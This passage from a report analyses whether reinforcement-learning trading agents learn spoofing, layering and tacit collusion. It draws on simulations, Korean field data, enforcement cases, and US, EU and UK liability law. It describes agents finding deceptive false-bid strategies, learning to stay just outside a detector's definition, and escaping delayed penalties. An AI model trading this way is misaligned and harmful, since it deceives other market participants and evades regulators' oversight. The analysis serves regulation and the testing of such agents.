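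This is good evidence against one spoofer, which followed a rule designed for continuous trading. A learner trained in a call market might place smaller bids, or place them further from the best price, but the study didn't test one. The results for the market as a whole are also hard to reconcile with those for individual traders. Liu and colleagues report that spoofing cut the call market's efficiency, the share of possible gains that traders achieve, from 0.77 to 0.60, but in their figures the other traders gained more in total than the spoofer lost.

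Major exchanges had not adopted frequent call markets as their main system when *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) was published, though it mentions a London platform, Turquoise, that runs randomly timed auctions every few seconds. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that several European venues run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. The interval between auctions is hard to set because prices go stale if it is too long, and faster traders keep some of their advantage if it is too short.

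An exchange can also hide part of the order book. Wang and colleagues simulated one that concealed the best one, two or four price levels on each side, which forced the spoofer to place its false bid further back and greatly reduced its profit. With one or two levels hidden, the book remained useful to honest traders who read it, but hiding four could lead many of them to stop using it. The spoofer could look for the hidden prices by sending single-unit test orders, but the researchers concluded that the effort and risk outweighed the gain.

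The simulation may overstate how well hiding the two best price levels protects against manipulation. Sarao placed his layered orders at least three or four ticks from the best ask, so an exchange that hid only those two levels would still have displayed his orders to everyone.

### What the simulated markets leave out

The false orders in these simulations are very large by real standards. In Wang and colleagues' smaller market, an average of 12 units waited on each side, so a false bid for 200 units made up about 94 per cent of the bid side. Sarao's layered orders on the day of the flash crash made up 20 to 29 per cent of the sell side, and Coscia's made up about 75 per cent of all orders near the best prices. A real trader might ignore or suspect an order much larger than the rest of the book, but the simulated traders that read the book do neither.

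Their spoofer also pays no fees and runs no risk that its false bids will trade. Byrd's learner faced both fees and this risk, which is more realistic, but its opponents never changed their trading rule however much they lost. On a real exchange, Coscia's trading drove at least one firm away. In real markets, profits as large as the simulated ones should therefore shrink as victims adapt or leave, but Sarao spoofed for five years, which suggests that the profits need not disappear.

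The simulations also leave out surveillance. *Sebi taps AI in growing fight against market manipulation and fraud* (Chakraborty and Bhatia) cites an unnamed source as saying that Sebi, India's market regulator, acted against a unit of JPMorgan Chase six days after the regulator's systems flagged suspicious trading in a new closing auction. Sebi then impounded the alleged gains and lifted a trading ban, and the investigation continues. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* reports similar plans in the United States.

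The effect of surveillance would depend on how much the agent gains from manipulation. If a regulator had a one-in-ten chance each day of catching Byrd's learner and banning it for good, the learner, earning \$61,764 a day, would make about \$618,000 on average before the ban. Byrd's honest policy would need nearly five years to match that. In the smaller market of Wang and colleagues, where spoofing adds 2 per cent, the same risk would make spoofing a bad choice. However, a learner has to experience a penalty to take it into account, and it cannot learn from a ban that ends its trading. The designer would therefore have to include the expected penalty in the reward.

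Calibrating a simulator to real data solves only some of these problems. Researchers can adjust the simulated traders until prices and order flow resemble those of an actual stock on an ordinary day, but the simulation may still respond differently from the real market to a false order.

Gould and Bonart found that order imbalance predicts the next price change. Traders could produce this pattern by reading the order book and buying whenever bids outweigh asks, or without looking at the book, if the same news made them both post bids and buy at the market price. A false bid would move the price only in the first case. Testimony at Coscia's trial that programs reacted to large orders supports the first explanation for part of the market, but does not establish how large a part. That proportion is the most important number for simulating how false bids affect prices, and ordinary data do not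 show it.

### Recorded prices do not react

Developers often train and test trading agents on recorded prices instead of a simulator. In the earlier example of a trader with 100 shares, posting the false bid in such a replay still costs 10 cents, but it cannot change what the recorded buyers paid, so the \$3 profit never appears. The learner comes to estimate the value of the false bid at minus 10 cents, and sells at once instead.

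Mizuta's experiment comes closest to a direct test. Manipulation disappeared when he switched off price impact. But he studied buying and reselling, and nobody seems to have run an equivalent comparison for an agent that can place and cancel orders.

Replay of historical market data is common in published work on trading agents. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 systems, most of them built on language models, that researchers had tested in backtests, simulations or live trading. Only 47 reported explicit trading costs, and the survey lists market impact among the open problems. Agents developed without market impact, where their orders don't move prices, have had no chance to learn that placing false orders can be profitable.

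In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Zheng (2026) trained three kinds of agent and ran a pilot on hourly cryptocurrency data. He calls one kind a manipulator because of its reward, but the label can mislead. The manipulators went through the fewest periods of market stress, and those periods lasted the longest. If the recorded prices did not respond to their trades, this result describes how they coped with price swings rather than how they caused them.

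Replay protects against learned spoofing only while the agent trains in the replay. If a firm lets it keep learning after deployment, other traders can react to its orders and change what it earns. Suppose each false bid earns an extra \$3 on average, but other price movements give individual results a standard deviation of \$30. After 400 attempts, the average gain is twice its standard error and starts to become distinguishable from chance. Coscia's program often repeated its pattern hundreds of times a day, so a similarly fast agent could collect that much evidence within days. If other traders reacted only one time in ten, the average gain would be 30 cents and the agent would need 40,000 attempts, each with some risk that the false bid would trade.

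Most learning agents would never discover by chance that placing large bids while holding stock can benefit them, because they would have to do it many times before the benefit became clear. A reactive simulator makes that repetition easy. If its background traders react to false orders roughly as real traders do, it is therefore both more realistic and more dangerous for training an agent than a simulator that doesn't react.

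### Spoofing on the Korea Exchange

The best field evidence that spoofing is profitable comes from the Korea Exchange. *Microstructure-based manipulation* (Lee, Eom and Park, 2013) used the exchange's complete intraday order and trade data, with a code for each account, to link orders that had little chance of trading to what the same investor did next. It found that investors who placed such orders made substantial extra profits. About half of the spoofing orders accompanied day trading.

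The investors chose companies whose managers disclosed less, and stocks with volatile returns, low prices and low market values. This fits the simulations by Gu and colleagues, in which thin markets were the easiest to exploit, although a small company's stock is not always thinly traded.

The extra profits alone do not prove that the false orders worked, since people who spoof may also be better at short-term trading. Spoofing orders also became far less common after the exchange changed what it disclosed about waiting orders, which is more persuasive evidence. Under the old rule, an order with little chance of trading could create the impression of a large imbalance. Honest investors would have had little reason to withdraw their bids after the change, whereas spoofers need other traders to see their orders. Other things may have changed at the same time, and the comparison has no second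 exchange as a control, but the decline also supports the idea behind the simulated exchange that hid part of its book.

Coscia's \$1.4 million and the \$12.87 million that Sarao admitted also suggest that spoofing can be profitable, although prosecutors tend to pursue spoofers who succeeded. Together with the Korean data, these cases make it likely that real markets contain the reward that Byrd's learner found. They are much weaker evidence about whether a program would find it without help, since the people involved already knew what they were looking for.

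### What regulators say about live trading

There is little public information about how trading firms use reinforcement learning. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, a private industry body, presents practitioners' views. According to Lambert's *AI in Markets* (2026), the review concludes that AI has become more embedded in trading but does not yet deal with the market autonomously. This is reassuring about agents that keep learning on their own, but less so about an agent that a firm has trained in a simulator and then frozen, because its fixed policy might look like any other trading program.

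In a paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum, the economist Goldstein (2026) describes the technology in stronger terms. He writes that AI-powered algorithms are new in that they find their own strategies through reinforcement learning instead of following the instructions of the people who deploy them. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), which features Goldstein and Winston Wei Dou, introduces research on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices are rising. Both sources discuss what such algorithms can do, while the FMSB's conclusion is about what firms currently allow.

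Regulators have mostly issued warnings. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that advanced trading models might learn to manipulate markets to "exploit profit-making opportunities", as quoted in TechYes' *Autonomous AI could crash trading markets*. In April 2026, the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) warned that AI trading systems can contribute to manipulation without explicit coordination and announced closer supervision, according to TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* (2026).

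The AFM also expects manipulators to change their methods. It says that as more models trade on news and social media, one well-placed false report could trigger hundreds of them within seconds, without any misleading orders. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), the AFM's factsheet on the same work, describes the report as exploratory and a starting point for further research. Such a warning shows that officials consider learned manipulation plausible, but it is not evidence that it has happened.

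### No known case, and why one would be hard to see

Searches of the news and the web in October 2026 found no enforcement action that blamed manipulation on a self-taught program. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, a commentary for lawyers, Hall (2026) notes that earlier that summer he had still treated as hypothetical a system that develops a manipulative strategy no human designed.

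The recent cases found involve people and firms. In July 2025, India's market regulator, Sebi, accused the trading firm Jane Street of manipulating an index of Indian bank shares, which the firm denies. South Korea's financial supervisor blamed traders using automated tools for spoofed orders and inflated volumes in cryptocurrency trading, according to Cointelegraph's *South Korea says API crypto trading now makes up 30% of market*.

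The absence of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because public market data do not identify who placed an order. In the earlier example, the data would show a bid for 4,000 shares appearing, 100 shares being sold, and the bid disappearing. This looks like spoofing if one trader did all three, but if the seller had nothing to do with the bid, it is normal activity on an exchange where, as Wang and colleagues note, the median limit order lasts less than a second.

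Exchanges and regulators can see more, but a trader with several accounts can still look like several traders. In July 2025, South Korea announced that it would let the Korea Exchange monitor individuals instead of accounts, using disguised versions of their national registration numbers, according to MLex's (2025) summary of the official statement. The exchange also gives each registered high-frequency algorithmic trader an identifying code, as the Financial Services Commission's *SFC Imposes Penalty Surcharge on Overseas-based Financial Investment Entity for Market Disturbance* (2023) describes.

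Such a code can lead an investigator to the trader behind an order, but a trained policy can leave the same order records as a written program. An investigator with a convincing pattern of orders may have little reason to ask the firm how the strategy arose. A regulator could therefore have already penalised a learned spoofer and described it as an ordinary one. A learner might also find forms of spoofing that look more like honest trading than Coscia's or Sarao's did, and these would be less likely to attract an investigation.

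## How the law treats manipulation that nobody intended

Suppose a firm under investigation for spoofing explains how its strategy arose. It trained an agent in a simulator and rewarded it for profit after trading costs. Before letting the agent trade, the firm tested only how much money it could lose. The agent then began to buy, post large bids just below the market, sell once the bids had raised the price, and cancel the bids. The firm had not asked for this and did not notice it for two months. The firm's legal position depends on what it trades, where it trades, and what its staff knew at each point.

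### Three offences with different mental states

In US futures markets, the spoofing ban applies only to someone who bids or offers with the intent to cancel. According to the CFTC's guidance on the ban, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), that intent must go "beyond recklessness", so accidents and negligence do not count. A single order placed with that intent can be a violation.

US law recognizes intent only in humans, according to *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?* (Scopino, 2014), which gives the personal view of a law professor who was also special counsel at the CFTC. On this view, the agent has no legal intent, even though it cancels nearly all its false bids, which looks very much like intent. Scopino concludes that spoofing could be illegal when a person does it and lawful when an automated system does it independently,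 although the effect on the market is the same. The Commodity Exchange Act makes a company responsible for violations its employees commit in their work, but no employee commits one in the first two months.

Congress banned two other practices in the same section and did not require the same mental state for them.

| Banned practice | Mental state required |
|---|---|
| Buying above the lowest available offer, or selling below the highest available bid | None |
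| Disrupting orderly trading in the closing period | Recklessness |
| Spoofing | Intent to cancel before execution |

Trading firms asked the CFTC to make intent to manipulate an element of these offences, because without it honest trading can look the same as the banned kind. The CFTC refused because the statute contains no such requirement. A prosecutor therefore has to show only that a spoofer meant to cancel the orders, not that the spoofer wanted to mislead anyone. A trading agent that has learned to spoof lacks this intent to cancel.

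It would be easier for the CFTC to bring a case over an agent that learned to push a settlement price, because recklessness is enough for a violation during the closing period. The CFTC would still have to show that a person intentionally or recklessly disregarded the risk to orderly trading, since a large price move is not a violation by itself.

### Fraud rules that accept recklessness

The CFTC also has an anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, which covers manipulative schemes used "intentionally or recklessly". Conduct is reckless if it departs so far from ordinary care that it is very difficult to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. Testing an agent only for losses is careless, but probably not reckless if nobody at the firm had heard of learned spoofing. That excuse weakens as more experiments like Byrd's appear, and it would be very weak for a developer who had read them.

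For an agent that trades US shares, the main anti-fraud provision is section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act. It requires scienter, a guilty state of mind, and federal appeals courts generally accept recklessness as sufficient. Another section of the same act covers trades that create the appearance of active trading or move a price, but only if the trader's purpose was to induce others to buy or sell. Hall points out that securities laws are often based on the assumption that an identifiable human made a decision, formed an intent and stayed in control.

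One legal argument requires the SEC to prove only negligence. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the SEC does not have to prove scienter under a part of the Securities Act that covers business practices operating as a fraud on a purchaser. The SEC could try this argument because the hypothetical agent sells to buyers whom its false bids have misled. The argument would not work if the agent posted false asks to buy at a lower price, because the people it misled would be sellers.

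Agents that learn to manipulate prices through real trades raise a further difficulty. The lawyers Houck and Stuart argue that courts have consistently required specific intent when the alleged manipulation is genuine open-market trading, and that Congress never meant the CFTC's anti-fraud power to go further. Their argument could help the owner of an agent that pumps a price by buying, but not a spoofer, whose bids are deceptive. Federal appeals courts are sharply split over whether trading alone can ever be illegal manipulation, according to *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (Fox, Glosten and colleagues, 2018).

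### When the firm finds out

In the third month, a compliance analyst reports that the agent cancels 99 per cent of its large bids, usually just after it has sold. The head of trading reads the report, sees that the agent is profitable, and leaves it running.

A prosecutor can now point to a person's decision, as in Coscia's case. The head of trading did not design the agent but knows what it will do and chooses to send orders through it. A defence lawyer could reply that expecting the bids to be cancelled is different from wanting them to be, but that argument is weak when the agent makes money partly by cancelling them.

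| What the firm's staff knew | Spoofing ban | CFTC anti-fraud rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had considered manipulation | Very unlikely to apply | Unlikely to apply |
| Staff saw the cancellations but did not look into them | Unlikely to apply | Arguable |
| A manager understood the pattern and left the agent running | Good case | Strong case |

No court has decided such a case, so these are estimates. A criminal prosecutor would also have to prove the manager's intent beyond a reasonable doubt, a higher standard than the CFTC faces in a civil case.

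The agent's policy could still give its manager a defence. In the model by Cartea and colleagues, some market makers place a large bid to unbalance the order book but are better off if it fills. A manager who knowingly runs such an agent may hope that its bids will fill, and so lack the intent to cancel that the spoofing ban requires. The anti-fraud rule would fit this conduct better.

Knowledge gained in the third month also does not establish intent for the first two. This gives firms a reason not to investigate, but US courts limit how far deliberate ignorance can protect a defendant. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge if a person believed that a fact was probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. This standard could cover a developer who suspected spoofing and cancelled the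 test that would have revealed it, but it would not cover one who never thought of running the test.

### The duty to supervise

Scopino proposes using an existing rule, CFTC Regulation 166.3, when nobody intended the manipulation. The rule requires people and firms that must register with the agency to supervise their employees diligently. In practice, the CFTC and the courts ask whether the supervision was reasonable, which is close to a negligence standard. They have applied the rule to foreign exchange dealers whose staff failed to oversee electronic platforms that systematically disadvantaged customers. Scopino argues that it could also cover firms whose employees fail to monitor an automated trader for spoofing.

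In January 2017, the CFTC imposed a \$25 million penalty on Citigroup Global Markets in its first settlement of a supervision case over spoofing with a registered firm. According to Trading Technologies (2018), a trading software company, five of the firm's traders had spoofed US Treasury futures more than 2,500 times. The CFTC found that the firm had not trained them properly about spoofing and had lacked adequate systems and controls. Because the penalty covered both the spoofing and the poor supervision, it does not show what the CFTC would demand from a firm where only a program had spoofed.

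If the hypothetical firm had been registered, its loss-only test would be good evidence of inadequate supervision. But a firm that trades only its own money may not have to register, and other traders cannot sue anyone for breaking the supervision rule. In 2015 the CFTC proposed registration, testing and other duties for many automated traders. It withdrew the plan in 2020 and adopted broader principles for exchanges instead.

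Recent changes in enforcement matter more for this case than any change in the definition of spoofing. In a speech on 31 March 2026, the CFTC's new enforcement director, David Miller, said that "the era of regulation by enforcement is over" (Yatter, Young and Federico, 2026, *New CFTC Enforcement Director Speaks on Priorities, Insider Trading in Prediction Markets*). Disruptive trading, including spoofing, is still one of his five priorities (Clifford Chance, 2026).

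But the CFTC now brings far fewer cases. The futures industry association FIA (2026) counted 58 CFTC enforcement actions in the 2024 fiscal year, and only 11 new ones between the change of administration in January 2025 and April 2026. Under a 2025 advisory, only material compliance violations go to the enforcement division (Paul Weiss, *CFTC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*). Two months of spoofing by a firm's agent might well count as material, but failing to run the right tests might not on its own.

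The CFTC still brings ordinary spoofing cases. In May 2026 a New York trader, Sidney Lebental, agreed to pay \$200,000 over alleged spoofing in Treasury futures, without admitting or denying the claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC \$200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026). It is less clear how the agency would treat a program acting alone. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) reports that the agency added to the agenda of a 28 October public forum the question of whether and how its rules apply to such agents.

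### European rules based on the signal

If the same agent traded shares in Paris, the regulator could start by examining its orders. Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers any order that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. It expressly includes orders that algorithms place and cancel. Amendments that took effect in June 2026 changed when companies must disclose inside information, but did not change this definition.

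The agent's bids made it look to other traders as if somebody wanted a large number of shares, but the agent almost never bought any through those bids. The regulator could therefore fine the firm for the first two months without proving what anyone there intended. The firm could defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons and had followed a market practice that the authorities formally accept. But the accepted practices are few and mostly concern contracts to provide liquidity in a company's own shares.

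Intent still matters in parts of the European system. A supplementary regulation describes layering and spoofing partly in terms of orders the trader does not intend to execute, so a regulator relying on that description might have to consider the firm's purpose. Someone who submits false figures for a benchmark breaks the rules only if they knew, or ought to have known, that the figures were false. A separate directive requires EU countries to treat manipulation as a crime only when it is serious and intentional.

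Britain has its own version of the regulation, and its courts had rejected a general intent requirement even under the older rules. In 2010 the market maker Winterflood Securities appealed against a £4 million fine, arguing that market abuse required a purpose of misleading the market, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. Prosecutors must, however, show that a defendant intended to create a misleading impression to prove the criminal offence of creating one. In London, the hypothetical firm could therefore face a fine for the first two months, but probably not a prosecution.

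### A breach before the first false bid

The EU's detailed rules on algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, also require firms to test an algorithm before using it and again after any substantial update. The tests must ensure, among other things, that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. Firms must also monitor their own orders automatically for signs of manipulation and be able to cancel all of them at once. Britain kept this framework after it left the EU.

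The hypothetical firm would have broken these rules by testing only for losses, even if the agent had never spoofed. Unlike the CFTC's supervision rule, the main EU duties also apply to many firms that trade only their own money, if they are members of an exchange.

RTS 6 is hard to apply to an agent whose method nobody specified. If "unintended" means anything the firm did not foresee, nearly every useful thing the agent learned would fail the test. If it means anything contrary to the firm's goal, profitable spoofing would pass. The sensible reading is that the firm must also look for prohibited behaviour, even if it is profitable.

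If an agent keeps learning after deployment, many small updates can also add up to a substantial change without any single update requiring a new test. Kurshan and colleagues argue that one-time validation is inadequate for systems that change in this way. The Dutch regulator, AFM, evidently saw difficulties too, since its *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* includes an annex on articles of RTS 6 that a lack of explainability might affect.

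The EU's AI Act does not fill the gap, because it does not list trading algorithms among its high-risk uses. In *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading*, Azzutti (2024) instead looks to the act for ideas about how to govern these algorithms.

### Who could be liable

The trading firm is the most likely defendant. It chose the agent's reward, ran the tests, owned the account and kept the profit. In the EU and Britain, regulators can fine it for the misleading orders or for its poor testing. In the United States, they would need to prove that someone acted knowingly or recklessly, bring a fraud claim based on negligence, or use a supervision rule that covers the firm.

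**The developer** is better protected, particularly one who works for an outside software company. Thakkar's case depended on what he knew about his customer's plans, but the developer of a general profit-seeking agent may know of no such plans. Aiding and abetting also requires someone else to commit the offence, and if nobody at the trading firm intended to cancel the bids, nobody there committed spoofing. At US brokers, however, the people mainly responsible for designing trading algorithms must register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees the brokers and can discipline those people directly.

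The supervisor who left the agent running is in the worst legal position of any individual, because the analyst's report proves what the supervisor knew. A US case over conduct before that report would have to rest on a failure to supervise. The EU's regulation also extends a company's liability to individuals who took part in the decision to carry out the conduct. The head of trading clearly fits that description in the third month, but much less clearly in the first.

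The broker that connects the firm to the exchange also has duties. Under an SEC rule, a US broker that gives customers access to a stock exchange must maintain controls and supervisory procedures reasonably designed to ensure compliance with regulatory requirements. European brokers that offer direct access must monitor their customers' orders for market abuse. But a broker can check only the orders that pass through it, so if the agent posted its bids through one broker and sold through another, neither would see the full pattern.

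Brokers may matter most when the agent's owner is a private individual with no duty to test anything. Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Employee Share Plans*, an article on UK insider dealing rules, cites the retail broker Robinhood as saying that since May 2026 more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for trading by AI agents. The article argues that humans still influence such trading, but that their influence has "moved upstream" into the agent's mandate, data and limits. This suggests investigating what the customer asked for and what the provider allowed, as well as the final order.

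### Defining the offence by conduct

Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman, some of whom worked on the benchmark manipulation experiments, favour defining manipulation by conduct and putting more effort into prevention. A regulator could then prove a violation from order records, and a firm could test for it in advance, without either having to establish what a person intended.

FINRA already has a rule of this kind. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-22* describes two patterns of trading that its members may not follow frequently. The first has four elements:

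- a trader enters several limit orders at different prices on one side of the market;
- supply and demand then change;
- the trader enters an order on the other side, and it executes; and
- the trader cancels the original orders.

In the second pattern, a trader places an order inside the spread, another participant joins at the new price, and the trader then trades against that participant.

The rule contains no express requirement of intent. FINRA's *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations* applies it to patterns spread over several exchanges, normally regardless of the order of events. FINRA also forbids its members to facilitate the trading, which matters for a broker whose customer owns the agent. It can seek a cease-and-desist order against the trading.

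Coscia's three large asks at falling prices fit the first pattern well. The hypothetical agent might fall outside the definition if it posts a single large bid, because it has not entered several orders at different prices, and a bid below the best one does not narrow the spread. FINRA could turn to its broader rules, but the example shows that a precise definition of spoofing can leave out a simple version of it. If a firm used the definition to penalise its agent during training, the agent could learn to stay just outside it, as Byrd's learners may have done with his detector.

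The same definition can catch honest traders. Suppose a market maker bids for 300 shares at each of \$9.99, \$9.98 and \$9.97, and offers 300 at \$10.01. Good news arrives, other traders raise their bids, and somebody buys the 300 shares on offer. The market maker then cancels its three bids and posts new ones a cent higher. This sequence has every element of the first pattern, and a market maker may repeat it hundreds of times a day. Yet its bids were genuine, because it would have bought if somebody had sold to it.

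Trading firms raised essentially this objection to the CFTC's spoofing guidance, and it is a good one. If honest quoting can lead to a fine, market makers will probably post smaller orders or charge a wider spread, and ordinary investors will pay for it. A better conduct rule could also compare how often large and small orders fill, which distinguished Coscia from other traders. An agent could still get around this rule by accepting a few unwanted fills, if they cost less than the manipulation earned.

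Legislators can reduce the harm from such mistakes by varying the penalty with intent. The European approach already does this to some extent by requiring intent for criminal sanctions but not for fines. The hypothetical firm would face a fine for the first two months of manipulation and an order to fix the agent, and it could be prosecuted only for what happened after the report.

### Opacity and the incentive to test

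Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021), in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, doubt that existing law can cope with "black box" trading algorithms, arguing that such algorithms can undermine legal tests of both intent and causation. Europe's rules judge orders by the signals they give the market, which removes much of the problem of intent, but a regulator must still detect the orders and link them to a responsible person. In *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime*, Azzutti questions whether EU enforcement is a credible deterrent to manipulation, partly because EU markets are spread across borders and self-learning systems make it harder to assign liability.

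A fine can change how much a firm spends on testing, even though it cannot deter the agent itself. Suppose that the fine for spoofing is \$5 million, and that proper tests cost \$200,000 and cut the chance that an agent will spoof from 20 per cent to 2 per cent.

| Rule | Chance of detection | Expected fine without tests | Expected fine with tests | Saving from tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent required | Any | \$0 | \$0 | \$0 |
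| Intent not required | 30% | \$300,000 | \$30,000 | \$270,000 |
| Intent not required | 10% | \$100,000 | \$10,000 | \$90,000 |

If liability requires intent, a firm that knows nothing about its agent's methods has no financial reason to find out. Without that requirement, testing the agent is worth the cost if regulators detect 30 per cent of spoofing agents, but not if they detect only 10 per cent. Azzutti's doubts about detection therefore also apply to rules that ignore intent.

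A separate duty to test avoids much of this problem, because an inspector doesn't have to catch the agent spoofing to find that a firm skipped its tests. With a one-in-ten chance of inspection and a \$3 million fine for having no tests, the expected penalty would be \$300,000, enough to make the firm spend the \$200,000 on testing. The inspector would also have to judge the quality of the tests, or firms would buy the cheapest ones that satisfied the rule. *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, a later paper by Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, considers regulation across a system's whole life cycle rather than only after something has gone wrong.

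Scopino's proposals would bring US law closer to this. The CFTC, or the futures industry's own regulator, could explicitly require registered firms to monitor automated traders for conduct that resembles the banned practices. If that were not enough, Congress could write the duty into the statute and let injured traders sue firms that failed to meet it. Private suits would let victims recover their losses, but would expose market makers to claims from anyone who had traded against a quote just before it disappeared. A rule for registered firms alone would be easier to adopt, but it would not cover the hypothetical firm if it traded only its own money and did not have to register.

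## What follows from delegating a profit goal

Laws against manipulation act on people and firms. They change what a profit-seeking agent does only if somebody builds them into its training or into the system that sends its orders. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Training favours the policy that earns the most reward from the available actions, given how the training market responds.
2. If other traders react to false bids, a policy that places them can earn more than one that does not.
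3. A ban on spoofing does not by itself change those reactions, so an agent trained with the ban in force learns the same policy as one trained without it.
4. The ban can therefore change the agent's trading only by removing an action, altering the reward, or stopping some orders before they reach the exchange.

Byrd removed actions by training a learner that could not post or cancel bids, and he altered the reward by using his detector to shrink the profit from suspicious sales. Another way to alter the reward is to leave a benchmark contract out of it.

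The effect of a check on orders depends on when the firm installs it. An agent that trains with the check in place may learn to get around it. If the firm adds the check after training, the agent keeps trying to place the blocked orders but cannot adapt.

Step 1 is an idealization. Warlick's learner often made money without spoofing, so training does not always end at the most profitable policy. Language models also retain tendencies from their earlier training, so a written rule can influence their behavior without changing their reward.

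### How large a penalty has to be

Manipulation pays on average when

$$G > pF$$

where *G* is the gain, *p* the probability of being caught, and *F* everything the trader then has to pay, including repayment of the gain. The break-even probability is *G*/*F*. We can work it out for Coscia and Sarao from what the authorities took.

| | Gain | Repayment and fines | Break-even chance of being caught |
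|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia | \$1.7 million | \$4.5 million | 37% |
| Sarao | \$12.9 million | \$38.6 million | 33% |

Coscia's gain here is the sum of the FCA's figure for London and the CFTC's \$1.4 million, so it may count some profit twice. The table also leaves out prison, which a person would weigh heavily. Sarao's payments were three times his gain, so his threshold is one-third. The threshold would be the same for a scheme ten times as large if the payments grew in proportion.

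Because a learner responds only to penalties it receives in training, a rare fine may not affect it. Suppose a false bid earns \$3 and one in 1,000 brings a \$5,000 fine. The average fine is \$5 per bid, so anybody who knew these figures would stop. An agent that tried 500 false bids in training would have a 61 per cent chance of never being fined, and its estimates would be the same as if false bids were legal. Subtracting \$5 from the agent's reward for every false bid would avoid this, but the training program would have to recognize false bids.

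### A penalty 1,000 steps away

Delay weakens a penalty even when the agent does incur it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty 1,000 steps away keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of its weight, or about 0.00004, so a \$5 million fine counts as \$216. If the agent makes one decision a second, 1,000 steps take less than 17 minutes. A penalty that arrives at the same time on the next trading day, 23,400 steps later, keeps only about 10⁻¹⁰² of its weight.

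The designer could choose a higher discount factor. The factor would have to be about 0.99999988 for a fine to keep half its weight after a year of trading at one decision a second. The agent would then have to learn which of nearly six million decisions had caused the fine.

Real fines take even longer. Coscia stopped using his programs in October 2011, and regulators fined him in July 2013. A firm that trains an agent in a simulator finishes long before any regulator acts, so the fine can't affect the training, whatever the discount factor. Even an agent that keeps learning from live trading would not learn from the fine unless somebody entered it as a negative reward and linked it to the orders that caused it.

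### Whether fear of fines is enough

A firm can look further ahead than its agent and has a reputation to protect. If lost business doubled the cost of being caught from three to six times the gain, the probability of being caught at which manipulation breaks even would fall from 33 to 17 per cent. Many firms would then give up manipulation if they knew they were doing it. Fear of fines therefore deters manipulation only if it leads the firm to check its agent for it before trading.

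A firm's fear of being caught may also not deter the employee who chooses the agent. Suppose manipulation adds \$1 million to this year's profit and has a 20 per cent chance of costing the firm \$6 million in two years. The firm loses \$200,000 on average, but a manager who receives a tenth of the profit as a bonus gains \$100,000, unless the firm can take the bonus back. Some of Citigroup's traders spoofed even though the firm had a great deal of reputation to lose.

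### People who set goals for machines

The people who delegate therefore decide whether the training takes the law into account. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how honest people are when they instruct a machine. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents on average, while reporting a six every time earned 60.

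In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways. In the second study, 801 people chose whether to delegate. About half of those offered a machine used it, and the results were almost the same as in the first study.

| Who reported, and how | What the participant chose | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
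| Participant | Each number reported | About 95% |
| Machine following rules | The number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Machine trained on examples | One of three sets of past reports: honest, partly dishonest or always six | About 50% |
| Machine given a goal | A point on a seven-step dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The last figure needs some care because, if only the accuracy end of the dial counted as honest, as seems likely, a person choosing a setting at random would have been honest 14 per cent of the time. The share who cheated fully is better evidence that people wanted the money. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, reports that over 84 per cent of those who set a goal were dishonest, and that between a third and a half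 of those dishonest people cheated as much as possible. Full cheaters were therefore at least 28 per cent of everyone who used the dial, twice what random choice would produce.

A die-roll task cannot show how often trading firms would tolerate manipulation. The participants played for cents, risked no fine, and had no compliance department. They could earn more than chance allowed only by misreporting, whereas a developer who asks an agent for profit may simply hope that it will trade well.

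The experiments isolate the effect of how much a person has to spell out, which matters in a firm. Coscia had to describe a decoy to his programmer, much as participants in the rule condition had to write down each false report. Many people who would not write down false reports were willing to turn a dial towards profit. If traders behave similarly, giving agents profit goals will lead to more manipulation and fewer incriminating messages about it.

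In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. A firm that keeps its most profitable trained agent makes a similar choice, possibly without seeing how any of them made money.

### Collusion without a message

A check on orders works only if some order is objectionable by itself. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders that reached collusive profits by each placing smaller orders than they would have under competition.

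An invented example shows why this is profitable. Two traders know that a share is worth 12 cents more than its current price. Each lot of 100 shares that either buys raises the price by one cent, and both pay the final price.

| | Lots bought by each | Rise in price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 and 4 | 8 cents | \$16.00 and \$16.00 |
| Both hold back | 3 and 3 | 6 cents | \$18.00 and \$18.00 |
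| One breaks ranks | 4.5 and 3 | 7.5 cents | \$20.25 and \$13.50 |

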